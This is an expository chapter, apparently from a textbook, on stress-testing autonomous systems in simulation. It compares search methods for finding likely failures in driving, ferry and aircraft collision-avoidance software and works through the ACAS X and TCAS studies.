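Lee and colleagues' *differential* stress testing assesses blame without traffic rules. It runs two simulators on the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline system, such as an earlier version. The search gains $R_E$ if the tested system fails and loses $R_E$ if the baseline fails, so the event rewards cancel when no system could avoid the collision, but also when both systems fail because of a shared flaw. The reward also adds the baseline's miss distance, which has no upper limit. If $R_E$ is small, the search could gain more by steering the baseline's aircraft far apart than by making the tested system fail. Capping that distance would prevent this.

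### Rewarding failures that differ

A blame term doesn't stop the search from returning one blameworthy failure 25 times. For this, the 2019 study by Corso and colleagues pays a bonus for failures unlike those already found. It divides each path into $n$ segments, takes the centre $c^i$ of each, and defines the dissimilarity of two paths as the average distance between matching centres:

$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert.$$

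A new failure earns its average dissimilarity from the best failures so far, multiplied by a weight $\gamma$. With the same number of search iterations as before, the scenario with two cars again produced 25 failures:

| Type of failure | Standard reward | With dissimilarity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
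| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures point to possible weaknesses in the driving software that the standard reward missed. The other 15 show the limit of measuring difference by position. The search gets a bonus for finding both a pedestrian who walks into the stopped car from the left and one who does so from the right, because their paths are very different. It gets almost no bonus for two runs with nearly the same path, even if a sensor error caused one failure and late braking caused the other.

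With the bonus, the best run is also no longer guaranteed to be the most likely failure, because failures no longer all receive the same event reward. With $\gamma = 1$ per metre and a log-likelihood penalty, an extra five metres of average dissimilarity offsets a failure being about 150 times less likely. The bonus also depends on what the search has already found, so the same run scores lower later on, and a method that averages past returns mixes scores from different stages of the search. Corso and colleagues tested the blame and dissimilarity terms separately and left combining them to future work.

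## Choosing a search algorithm

Once the reward is defined, the tester needs an algorithm that finds runs with a high return. The choice depends largely on what the simulator exposes. Some algorithms need to read or set the state, some need to set the disturbance values, and others need only seeds or a score at the end of each run.

### Growing a tree through state space

An obvious candidate is the *rapidly exploring random tree*, an algorithm from robot path planning. It grows a tree of simulated states outward from the starting state, and each branch is a disturbance. In the basic loop described by Corso and colleagues, the algorithm picks a random target state, finds the nearest node in the tree, looks for a disturbance that moves the simulation from that node towards the target, and adds the resulting state as a new node. Because the targets are random, the tree keeps growing into new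 regions, so it can cover many combinations of positions and speeds without using a miss distance.

The algorithm can return to a node without knowing its hidden state by replaying the disturbances that led there. But to find the nearest node, it needs to know the state at every node. The tester could measure distance using only what is visible, such as the positions of the car and the pedestrian, but two nodes that look identical may have different hidden states. Even when the full state is visible, the method can fail because, as Lee and colleagues point out, no natural distance exists when a state has many variables of different types and scales. For example, it is unclear how many metres of position should count as much as one change of mode in the driving software.

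Some related methods need even more access to the simulator. Corso and colleagues describe a variant that searches backwards from a collision, and *multiple shooting*, which simulates short segments from random states and then tries to join them. Both require setting the simulator to arbitrary states, which replay can't do because it only reaches states the search has already visited.

### Tree search over seeds

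*Monte Carlo tree search* never has to compare states. Game-playing programs use it to choose moves. They play out many games from the current position, keep an average result for each move, and spend more of their games on the moves with the best averages. In Lee and colleagues' version for seed-action simulators, each node is a list of seeds instead of a board position. The root is the empty list, and following a branch adds one seed. Every iteration makes one complete run:

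1. Call Initialise and start at the root.
2. At each node, add one to its visit count $N$. If the node has fewer than $kN^{\alpha}$ seeds, draw a new seed at random and pass it to Step. Otherwise, pass Step the existing seed with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\ln N / n}$. Here $Q$ is the average return of the runs that used this seed at this node, $n$ is the number of those runs, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants.
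3. On reaching a list of seeds that isn't in the tree, add it as a new node.
4. Finish the run with random seeds. This stage is the *rollout*, and its disturbances come straight from the disturbance model.
5. Add one to $n$ for each seed chosen in step 2 and change its average to $Q + (q - Q)/n$, where $q$ is the return from that step to the end of the run.
6. If the whole run has the highest return so far, save its seeds.

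The search saves the best run separately because a run usually fails during its rollout, and the tree doesn't store the rollout's seeds. The averages can also hide the best run, since a seed that leads to one high-scoring failure and five harmless runs has a mediocre average.

The square-root term is a bonus for seeds that the search has rarely tried. Its constant $c$ has the same units as the return, so a value that suits one problem can work badly for another. Lee and colleagues used 100 in their aircraft tests. After 2,000 visits to a node, the bonus is then about 113 for a seed with six visits and 62 for a seed with twenty, so the second seed's return must be about 50 higher to make up the difference. If the miss distance is in feet, 50 is a small difference between two aircraft encounters. In the ten-step drift, where returns differ by only a few units, the same constant would spread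 the visits almost evenly over good and bad seeds.

The limit on new seeds in step 2, called *progressive widening*, keeps the tree from getting wider without getting deeper. Lee and colleagues set $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$. After 2,000 visits, the root may have

$$0.5 \times 2000^{0.85} \approx 320$$

seeds, or about six visits for each. In their 2020 crosswalk study, Koren and Kochenderfer kept $k$ at 0.5 but lowered the exponent to 0.5, which allows only about 22 seeds after the same number of visits, with some 90 visits each.

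The drift example shows the tradeoff between visiting each seed more often and trying more seeds. Suppose the miss distance is the only score. The nine disturbances after the first add a standard deviation of 3 to each result, while the first disturbance, set by the seed, has a standard deviation of 1. After six visits, a seed's average still has an error of about 1.2, so the search can barely distinguish a good seed from a bad one. Ninety visits per seed cut the error to about 0.3 but limit the search to 22 seeds instead of 320. The best seed then gives a first disturbance of 1.9 on average, instead of 2.9.

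The exponent also affects how far into the run the tree reaches. With an exponent of 0.85, an average seed at the root gets six visits. The first creates its node, and the other five go to two seeds at the next step, so an average branch runs out of visits after about three steps. An exponent of 0.5 extends this to about five steps. Lee and colleagues' encounters had up to 50 steps, so random rollouts made up most of each run, although the tree grows deeper where returns are good. The search still found near-collisions, while plain Monte Carlo simulation found none in the same computing time.

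### Networks that choose disturbances

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next disturbance based on the information the search has so far. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it after each batch of runs to make disturbances that led to high returns more likely. In the first crosswalk study by Koren and colleagues, the network received part of the simulator's state as input, while the tree search had access only to seeds.

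The published step counts make the tree search look worse than it was. Koren and colleagues averaged the steps to the first collision over 100 runs, then multiplied the average by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. They describe no such multiplication for the network, so the table gives the tree search's average without it.

| Scenario | Tree search: steps to first collision | Network: steps | Tree search: return | Same run with sensor noise set to zero | Network: return |
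|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m back | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m back | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

In the second scenario, where an ordinary walk across the road ends in a collision, the tree search found a collision in about 1/43 as many steps as the network. The network was still better at finding likely failures, even when the sensor noise in the tree search's runs was set to zero. With two pedestrians, one seed sets the movements of both. In the tree search's result, the pedestrian who wasn't hit suddenly accelerated towards the far side of the road, which lowered the return without contributing to the collision.

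A network that reads the simulator's state cannot be used with a closed simulator. In 2019, Koren and Kochenderfer replaced it with a recurrent network whose only input is the last disturbance it chose. In a deterministic simulator, past disturbances determine the hidden state, so the network's memory can in principle hold the information needed to infer that state. The method must control disturbances directly rather than through random seeds, because seeds have no meaningful order for a policy to learn.

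Splitting the range of each of the five starting values in half gave 32 bins for the test, and most of the searches ran from the centre of each bin. The last two rows of the table describe a single network that also received the starting values and trained on the whole range at once.

| Search | Bins with a collision | Average return of collisions | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −193 | −146 |
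| Network that reads the state | 29 | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, one per bin | 30 | −236 | −126 |
| Recurrent network for all bins, from the centres | 25 | −148 | −99 |
| Recurrent network for all bins, best start in each bin | 32 | −134 | −92 |

The recurrent network did about as well as the one that had access to the state, so hiding the state made almost no difference on this problem. The average returns may not be directly comparable, because each covers only the bins where that search found a collision, and the tree search may have missed the hard ones. The perfect score in the last row comes from an easier test, in which the network could try many starting points per bin.

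The single network converged on a solution after about 100 rounds of training. Koren and Kochenderfer describe each round's batch both as 500,000 steps and as 1,000 runs of at most 50 steps, so training took either 50 million steps or at most 5 million. Even the lower figure is impractical for a simulator that takes a minute per run.

### Optimising the whole run at once

Other algorithms ignore the order of the steps and treat the disturbance trajectory as one long list of numbers to adjust. They need only a score for each complete run, so they work with a simulator that has no Step function, as long as it accepts disturbance values.

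*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws trajectories from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, and moves the distribution towards the best ones. It also learns which inputs should change together, and stretches the distribution in directions that have recently led to improvement. Because it uses only the ranking, it can handle scores with kinks and jumps. Corso and colleagues note that falsification tools have used it without modification.

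*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of any untried trajectory and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm then runs a trajectory that looks either promising or informative. Choosing each run this carefully is worthwhile when simulation is slow. The model can also allow for scores that vary between repeats of the same run, so Bayesian optimisation is one of the better options for a simulator that fails the repeatability check.

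CMA-ES and Gaussian processes both handle long runs poorly because long runs have many inputs. CMA-ES has to learn a covariance matrix, which has 180,300 distinct entries for the crosswalk's 600 inputs. Gaussian processes become unreliable with many inputs and slow with many runs. Corso and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to search within a random low-dimensional subspace, and the other is to combine a rough model of the whole space with finer models of promising regions. Using control points is usually simpler.

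When these methods fit the problem, they can need very few simulated steps. In the drift example, the miss distance is $15 - \sum x_t$ for every run that doesn't fail, which is a linear function with eleven coefficients. A tester can determine it exactly from eleven well-chosen runs that don't fail, and the twelfth run can be the most likely failure. Those twelve runs take 120 simulated steps, compared with about 950 for the greedy seed search with replay. No real simulator is this simple, but the example shows how much information a tester gives up by controlling only seeds.

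### Go-Explore and the backward algorithm

All these searches perform poorly when there is no miss distance to show which harmless runs came close to failing. Go-Explore was designed for games in which the player gets no points for a long time, notably the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It keeps a collection of interesting moments, returns to one of them, and explores at random from there. In 2020, Koren and Kochenderfer adapted it to stress testing.

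Each stored moment is a *cell*, which the original algorithm identifies by a compressed version of the game's state. Koren and Kochenderfer couldn't use the state, so they identified each cell by the step number and the latest disturbance, rounded to a coarse grid. The cell stores the full history of disturbances that led to it, and the search returns to the cell by replaying them. If a new run reaches an existing cell with a better score, the new run's history replaces the stored one.

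Grouping runs into cells by time step and disturbance keeps the collection small. If the grid had three values for each of the six disturbances, 50 steps would produce at most 50 × 729 = 36,450 cells, while there are vastly more possible histories. However, a cell also groups unrelated situations. Two runs with the same disturbance at step 30 share a cell even if the pedestrian is in the road in one and on the kerb in the other, and the search discards one of them.

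The chance of choosing a cell as the next starting point is proportional to approximately

$$v\left(1 + \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n_s + 0.001}} + \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n_c + 0.001}}\right),$$

where $n_s$ counts how often the search has seen the cell, $n_c$ counts how often it has started from it, and $v$ estimates the return obtainable from it, based on the best cell that follows. A cell that the search has seen once and never started from gets about three times the weight it would have after one start. Anyone implementing this formula has to shift the values first. Rewards in this study are meant to be zero or negative, and with negative values the printed formula would favour the *worst* cells.

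Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with a tree search and a recurrent network at three levels of difficulty. They measured the pedestrian's starting distance from the middle of the car's lane. Each search ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

| Level | Pedestrian's start | Time steps | Miss distance in the reward | Tree search | Recurrent network | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
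| Easy | 4 m | 50 of 0.1 s | Yes | Found failures | Found the likeliest failure | Found the least likely failures |
| Medium | 6 m | 50 of 0.1 s | No | Found the likeliest failure | Found none | Found failures |
| Hard | 6 m | 100 of 0.05 s | No | Found none | Found none | Found failures |

Even the best failure the network found on the easy level was far from optimal. Koren and Kochenderfer designed that level so that a pedestrian who does nothing unusual gets hit, which makes the best possible return 0.

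Koren and Kochenderfer then refined every failure with the *backward algorithm*, which trains a network starting from the end of a known failure. The search first replays the failure up to its last step and trains the network on that step alone. It then moves the starting point back one step at a time, until the network controls the whole run. The original method trains at each starting point until the network matches the known failure. They instead gave each starting point a small, fixed amount of training, so the tester knows in advance how much training the refinement will take.

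In the drift example, one failure has ten disturbances of 2. If the network starts after the first nine, the sum is already 18, so it can learn to leave the last disturbance at 0. After eight, the sum is 16, and the last two can both be 0. After seven, it is 14, and the last three must add just over 1 in total, or about a third each. When the starting point reaches the beginning, the best answer is ten disturbances just above 1.5, which is the most likely failure. The network doesn't need a miss distance because it starts close to a failure at every stage.

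In the crosswalk study, refinement improved every failure the three searches found. On the easy level, it brought the results of the tree search and the network very close to 0. The refined Go-Explore failure was still less likely than the network's unrefined one. The refinement used a batch size of 5,000, ten times that of the searches, so some of the improvement may come from the extra simulation. Koren and Kochenderfer didn't give the searches the same extra simulation.

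One scenario can show that a search can fail where another succeeds, but this one can't establish why. Between easy and medium, the pedestrian's starting point changed and the miss distance was removed. Between medium and hard, the time step halved. If the range of accelerations stayed the same, the pedestrian's random changes of speed became about 30% smaller, which may have made the failure harder to reach even without the longer horizon. Koren and Kochenderfer also don't report repeating the searches with different random numbers, and luck matters a lot in a search for a rare event.

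A plain random search would have been a useful baseline. Both Go-Explore and the tree search drew their exploratory disturbances evenly from the allowed range instead of from the bell curve, which makes large disturbances far more common. In the drift, drawing each disturbance evenly between −3 and 3 produces a failure about once in 400 runs, compared with once in 950,000 under the disturbance model. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of Go-Explore's success came from its cells rather than from even sampling. Random sampling from a wider distribution takes minutes to set up, so it is a good first method for a tester who wants to find any failure at all.

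### What reading the state buys

The crosswalk comparisons mix differences in access with differences in algorithm. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel looked at access more directly. They tested the collision avoidance system of milliAmpere 2, a small driverless passenger ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry follows a fixed path and avoids other vessels only by changing speed.

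The grey-box search received the position and heading of every vessel, and directly set the other vessel's speed and heading and the noise in the ferry's tracking system. The black-box search passed in a seed every second and received only the likelihood, the failure flag and the distance. Each search ran 50,000 simulated encounters between the ferry and one fast-moving vessel. The grey-box search caused 4,493 collisions (9.0%) and the black-box search caused 4,035 (8.1%).

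An 11% increase is small for the extra engineering, and Vatle and colleagues recommend the black-box version for testers who don't know the simulator well. But failures are common in this scenario, and state information should matter most when they are rare. When nearly one encounter in ten ends in a collision, even a search that learns little will find thousands. The collision count also omits how likely the collisions were, and likelihood is what direct control improved most at the crosswalk. The grey-box search had both state information and direct control, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

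### When each run is slow

A detailed driving simulator can take minutes per run, which rules out any search that needs millions of steps. A tester who also has a fast, rough simulator can find a failure there and use the backward algorithm to reproduce it in the detailed one. The same disturbances may not cause a collision in the detailed simulator, because the car brakes or steers a little differently. Training then starts near the end of the replayed run, where changing a few disturbances may be enough to restore the failure, and moves the starting point earlier as it proceeds. Both simulators have to accept the same disturbance values at the same times. Seeds usually can't be reused, because the two programs turn the same seed into different disturbances. The method also can't start from a failure that the fast simulator can't produce, such as one caused by low sun blinding a camera when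 the fast simulator has no camera.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses between a fast and a slow simulator for each test. It first runs a set of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on pass or fail. An evolutionary search then proposes new scenarios. If the classifier predicts agreement with at least moderate confidence (a score above 0.8), the scenario runs in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the slow one. The search varies three to eleven settings per scenario, such as the pedestrian's speed, rather than a disturbance at every step.

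SimFusion was tested on two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, in three scenarios. Over six repeats of each, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the slow simulator, counting only failures that the slow simulator confirmed. It also made 31% fewer runs on the slow simulator. Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took another 7.4 hours. Spread over the six repeats, this raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

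The reason for the improvement is less clear. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion ran only 14% more tests than the slow-only search, but 60% of them failed instead of 20%, and saved time can't explain that higher failure rate. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, which they tested by replacing it with a random choice between simulators. SimFusion beat the random version by only 17% on Autoware Mini and 22% on FrenetiX. Those figures imply that choosing at random already found about twice as many failures as the slow simulator alone, so most of the gain seems to come from simply mixing the simulators.

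The fast simulators also missed most failures. They agreed with the slow ones on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but mostly on harmless ones. Of the scenarios that failed in the slow simulator, only 11% and 25% respectively also failed in the fast one. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% in the pedestrian scenario and 16% for FrenetiX turned out to be failures. SimFusion can therefore collect failures quickly, but its passing tests are weak evidence of safety.

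### Language models as the search

A language model can replace the numerical search, as in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. One benchmark requirement there is that a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. An open-weight model's recorded reasoning was simply that breaking this requirement takes full throttle and no brake, and its first input broke it.

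Most of that skill depends on the prompt explaining what the numbers mean. Given only numbered inputs and scores, the small model gpt-5-nano needed an average of 25.2 simulations to break the speed requirement and failed in one attempt out of ten. When the prompt also included the requirement and the signal names, it succeeded every time, after an average of 1.4 simulations.

On four requirements, the main model, gpt-5-mini, found no violation in any of its ten attempts, each limited to 100 simulations. FReaK, which fits a simplified model to the system and searches that model, found violations of all four in every attempt, in an average of 2.4 to 45.1 simulations. Two of the four requirements concern the car's gear. Gears change in whole steps, so the score stays flat while the inputs vary and gives the language model no feedback. On a requirement for a neural network controller, gpt-5-mini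 succeeded once in ten attempts, while uniform random inputs succeeded every time. More capable models did better in most of the comparisons, so current models would probably close some of these gaps.

Running fewer simulations doesn't always save time. With gpt-5-mini, each round took about 82 seconds on the car benchmark. On another requirement for the same car, the model needed 3.3 simulations and FReaK needed 7.4. At 82 seconds per round, the model would take about 270 seconds to avoid about four simulations, so it saves time only if each simulation takes more than about a minute, ignoring FReaK's own computing time.

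Like most falsification tools, the language model searches for the lowest robustness regardless of likelihood, so a tester who wants the most likely failure would have to refine its results, for instance with the backward algorithm.

### Requirements and warning signs

These searches are designed to find one good failure. A tester who wants a representative collection of failures needs a method that samples the failure distribution, such as a diffusion model. The warning signs in the table are reasons to change the settings or the method, and none of them means the system is safe.

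| Method | What it needs | Main strength | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidly exploring random tree | Readable state, a sensible distance between states, and replay or a settable state | Covers many states without a miss distance | New nodes keep landing next to old ones |
| Tree search over seeds | Seed control and exact replay | Works with a fully hidden state | Disturbances unrelated to the failure stay large; the tree is only a few steps deep |
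| Recurrent network | Direct control, a deterministic simulator and many cheap runs | Finds likely failures; one network can cover many starting conditions | Disturbances shrink towards their most likely values and no run fails |
| CMA-ES | Direct control and a score for each run | Needs no state or step-by-step access | Repeated searches stop at very different scores |
| Bayesian optimisation | Direct control, a score for each run and few inputs | Makes good use of slow or noisy runs | The model predicts new scores no better than their average |
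| Go-Explore | Direct control and exact replay | Can find failures without a miss distance | The first failure found hardly improves |
| Backward algorithm | A known failure, direct control and exact replay | Turns an unlikely failure into a likelier one | The refined run is no likelier than the original |
| Fast and slow simulators together | Matching scenarios in both | Finds more failures for the same computing time | Tests that pass in the fast simulator fail in the slow one |
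| Language model | Direct control, meaningful signal names and output signals | May find a failure in its first few runs | The score stays flat while the proposals change |

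## Worked example: an aircraft collision avoidance system

Lee and colleagues first used their tree search over seeds to test prototypes of ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), software that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was developing ACAS X, supplied each prototype as a compiled program with hidden state. Lee and colleagues wanted to know how near-collisions could still happen with the software running, so that its developers could fix the causes or judge the risk.

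### What the software tells pilots

Collision avoidance software is the last safeguard in the air, after flight planning and air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes two generations of it. The older one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), came into wide use on large aircraft in the mid-1990s. It projects both aircraft forward in a straight line and applies hand-written rules. ACAS X instead looks up a score for each possible instruction in a table, which its designers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. Its hidden state must include at least the previous instruction and a running estimate of the other aircraft's position and speed, because the lookup depends on both.

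Both systems issue *resolution advisories*, which give the pilot a vertical speed to reach or a limit to stay within. An advisory typically comes 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. The first advisory might be to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If that isn't enough, the software can strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute or change it to a descent.

In Lee and colleagues' simulator, pilots take five seconds to respond to the first advisory and three seconds to respond to each later one. They continue as before during the delay, then accelerate at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or a third for a strengthened advisory. A pilot in level flight who receives a climb advisory therefore reaches 1,500 feet per minute about 8 seconds after the advisory and has climbed 100 feet after about 10.5 seconds. If the advisory is wrong, little time remains to correct it.

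The failure event is a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events are actual collisions. Using near-collisions simplifies the simulator, which can treat each aircraft as a point.

### Setting up the search

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues used a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar records. One part of the model generates the starting positions, speeds and headings, and the other gives the probability of each change in the pilots' commands from one second to the next. Lee and colleagues drew each starting situation once and kept it fixed throughout the search.

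Only the disturbances varied during a search. They were the commands that pilots choose for themselves: how fast to change airspeed, how fast to climb or descend, and how sharply to turn. With two aircraft and 50 one-second steps, a run has up to 300 of these values. Once a pilot responds to an advisory, the advisory sets the vertical speed, but the other two commands remain random.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues first defined a reward of minus infinity for every run without a near-collision, which would have made the search work largely like random simulation. For the experiments, they replaced this reward with a penalty based on the distance of closest approach.

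For three-aircraft encounters, they spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle, all heading for the centre. Without intervention, their paths would cross there after about 40 seconds. The table gives the settings and results, including those of a later experiment that compared ACAS X with TCAS.

| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting situations | 100 | 100 | 2,700 for each system |
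| Runs per search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 pairs |
| ACAS X software version | 0.8.5 | 0.8.5 | 0.10.3 |
| Starting situations with a near-collision | 18 | 25 | 10 for ACAS X only, 22 for TCAS only |

The starting situations for two and three aircraft came from different sources, and each search for three aircraft had half as many runs as a search for two. So we can't conclude from the 25% for three aircraft that ACAS X handles them only slightly worse than two.

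### The comparison with random simulation

Lee and colleagues also gave the tree search and random simulation equal computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters, up to about 2,500 seconds each. The tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while random simulation found none.

This result is surprising. The later experiment took about 1.8 seconds per run, so random simulation at that speed would have made about 140,000 runs across the 100 encounters. An evaluation of a later ACAS X prototype on nearly six million encounters from the same radar-based model estimated the probability of a near-collision at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 140,000 runs should have produced about 24 near-collisions.

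A likely explanation is that a few starting situations carry most of the risk, and the sample of 100 contained none of them. The official evaluations also use sensor noise, which the stress test left out. Random simulation that drew a new starting situation for every run would have been a stronger baseline. At the official rate, it would need about 5,700 runs per near-collision, while the tree search used about 11,000 runs for each starting situation where it found one. The conditions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the tree search's clear advantage is in finding failures from a *given* start, where they may be far rarer than average.

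### A climb into the other aircraft

In one of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft swap altitudes just after the first advisory:

1. The two aircraft turn towards each other, which shortens the time to closest approach. Aircraft 1 is the higher of the two, so ACAS X tells its pilot to climb and tells the other pilot to stop climbing and then descend.
2. During the five-second delay, the pilots keep to their own plans and the aircraft cross in altitude. Aircraft 1 is now the lower one.
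3. The pilot of aircraft 1 obeys and starts to climb, towards an aircraft that has an advisory to descend.
4. ACAS X reverses both advisories and then strengthens them. But the pilots need three seconds to respond to each change, and meanwhile follow the previous advisory.
5. The near-collision occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

The first advisory was reasonable given the altitudes at the time. It became dangerous because of what the pilots did before responding, which ACAS X could not predict. Lee and colleagues also point to two earlier vertical manoeuvres by aircraft 1 and found that few near-collisions had a single cause.

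Some other failures were less informative. In several, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. In others, a pilot maneuvered strongly against the advisory for the first five seconds before obeying it. ACAS X resolved most milder cases of this kind.

### Three aircraft with conflicting instructions

When ACAS X issues an advisory, it also sends the other aircraft a coordination message, such as "do not climb", so that the two don't move in the same vertical direction. If three aircraft meet, each pair still settles separately which one goes above the other. Normally this leaves one aircraft in the middle, which receives "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from the other, so it stays level while the others pass above and below.

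Lee and colleagues found a failure in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages. This happens only if the pairwise decisions form a circle: A goes above B, B goes above C, and C goes above A. Each decision makes sense for its own pair, but no three altitudes satisfy all of them.

If every pair had kept its current altitude order, there could be no circle, so ACAS X must have advised at least one pair to swap altitudes. The advisories in the first account of the experiment fit this explanation. One aircraft received an advisory to descend, another to climb, and the third to climb through another aircraft's altitude. ACAS X then gave all three a special advisory for multiple threats, with the same vertical speed. The pilots complied, so the aircraft kept converging horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The near-collision occurred after 38 seconds.

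This problem comes from using pairwise messages for more than two aircraft. The ACAS X developers already knew about it, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. Still, the search found a real design fault in a compiled program without any information about the coordination logic, which is good evidence that the method works.

### Searching for failures that only one system has

Since ACAS X was going to replace TCAS, the FAA also needed to know where the new system did worse. A tester could search for ACAS X failures and keep those that TCAS avoids in a replay, but much of the search would go to encounters that neither system can resolve.

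*Differential adaptive stress testing*, which runs two simulators with shared seeds, avoids this by rewarding failures that occur only in the tested system. As long as the two systems give the same advisories, the pilots fly identically in both simulators. The pair works like a single seed-action simulator, so the tree search needs no changes. The reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both runs.

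Two details in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* matter to anyone repeating the experiment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues added a heavy penalty for runs in which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory, because the developers already knew about those failures and wanted to find others. Their formula also stops counting likelihood as soon as either system fails, so once the tested system has failed, the search can use very unlikely pilot commands to keep the baseline's aircraft apart without lowering the score. The formula in the later paper counts likelihood until both runs have ended.

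Sharing seeds doesn't fully separate the effect of the software from luck. Once the advisories differ, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different pilot commands in the two copies. TCAS may then avoid a near-collision partly because its simulated pilots happened to turn away. A tester could check for this by restarting both copies just before the advisories first differ, running many random continuations, and comparing how often each system fails.

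One of the ACAS X failures shows how much altitude aircraft need to level off from a fast climb or descent. Two aircraft approach vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second, and ACAS X tells both pilots to level off. At 70 feet per second, an aircraft covers 350 feet during the five-second delay and about 300 more while levelling off at a quarter of gravity. Together, the two aircraft use up about 1,300 feet of vertical separation. They cross in altitude, and ACAS X then strengthens the advisory in the original direction, which brings them back together. In the other copy, TCAS issues no advisory and no near-collision occurs.

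The reverse search, for encounters in which only TCAS fails, found one where two aircraft approach almost head-on at about the same altitude. TCAS issues its first advisories just as the aircraft cross in altitude, so obeying them brings the aircraft closer. TCAS then reverses the advisories, but the aircraft cross again before the pilots respond, and they nearly collide at the third crossing. ACAS X tells the aircraft to cross slightly earlier and doesn't change the instruction. Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking helped ACAS X, because both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes rounded to 25 feet.

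### Why 28 and 39 are not failure rates

Each search returned its ten highest-scoring paths, so 2,700 starting situations gave 27,000 paths for each system. Of these, 28 contained a near-collision that occurred only with ACAS X, and 39 contained one that occurred only with TCAS. Each search takes three hours of processor time, so 2,700 searches take about 11 months on a single processor.

The ratio of 28 to 27,000, about 0.1%, is not the probability of any event in real flight. The search steered the pilots towards trouble, so the 28 paths are not a random sample. The 27,000 depends only on how many paths Lee and colleagues chose to keep. They made 8.1 million paired runs for each system, and keeping the top 100 paths from each search instead of the top 10 would have changed both numbers. Encounters in which both systems fail are not counted.

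The paths aren't independent either, since one dangerous starting situation can supply up to ten. The 28 ACAS X paths came from 10 starting situations and the 39 TCAS paths from 22. Even if the paths were independent, two equally good systems would produce a gap as large as 28 to 39 more than one time in five. The split of 10 to 22 is better evidence of a difference, because chance would produce one at least as uneven only about one time in 20. But it measures how often this search succeeds within 3,000 paired runs, which may depend on how easily the search can find each system's failures.

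Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that the result agrees in direction with direct simulation, citing official evaluations that do estimate failure rates. On the set of nearly six million encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ with TCAS and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ with ACAS X, a ratio of 1.25. On a smaller and much more dangerous set of 100,000 encounters, the probabilities were 4.1% and 1.9%, a ratio of 2.2. Even a true failure rate therefore depends heavily on which encounters the evaluation includes.

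### What the test left out

Perfect compliance is the least realistic of the test's assumptions. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used European radar data covering nine million flight hours to check pilots' responses to TCAS. Pilots followed only 38% of advisories, and in 58% of cases they did the opposite or didn't follow the advisory. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), gives the share of opposite manoeuvres in the same study as 34%.

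These figures cast doubt on the decision to penalise runs in which pilots fly against an advisory. Lee and colleagues considered such behaviour very rare. The violent form that defeats ACAS X may be, but milder versions are common, and real pilots may not correct themselves after exactly five seconds as the simulated ones do. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed air traffic control instead of TCAS. A more realistic test would treat the response delay and the pilot's decision to obey as disturbances, with probabilities taken from the radar data.

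In these searches, every aircraft in an encounter also carried a working copy of the same system. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found that some aircraft fly over Europe every day with TCAS out of service or in a mode that never issues resolution advisories. Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives, so the two systems will have to coordinate, but none of these searches paired a TCAS aircraft with an ACAS X aircraft.

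The noiseless sensors also limit the test, because real systems estimate the other aircraft's direction from radio signals, with errors that persist over time. ACAS X accounts for the uncertainty in its estimates when selecting an action, and a test with perfect measurements does little to exercise that part of the design.

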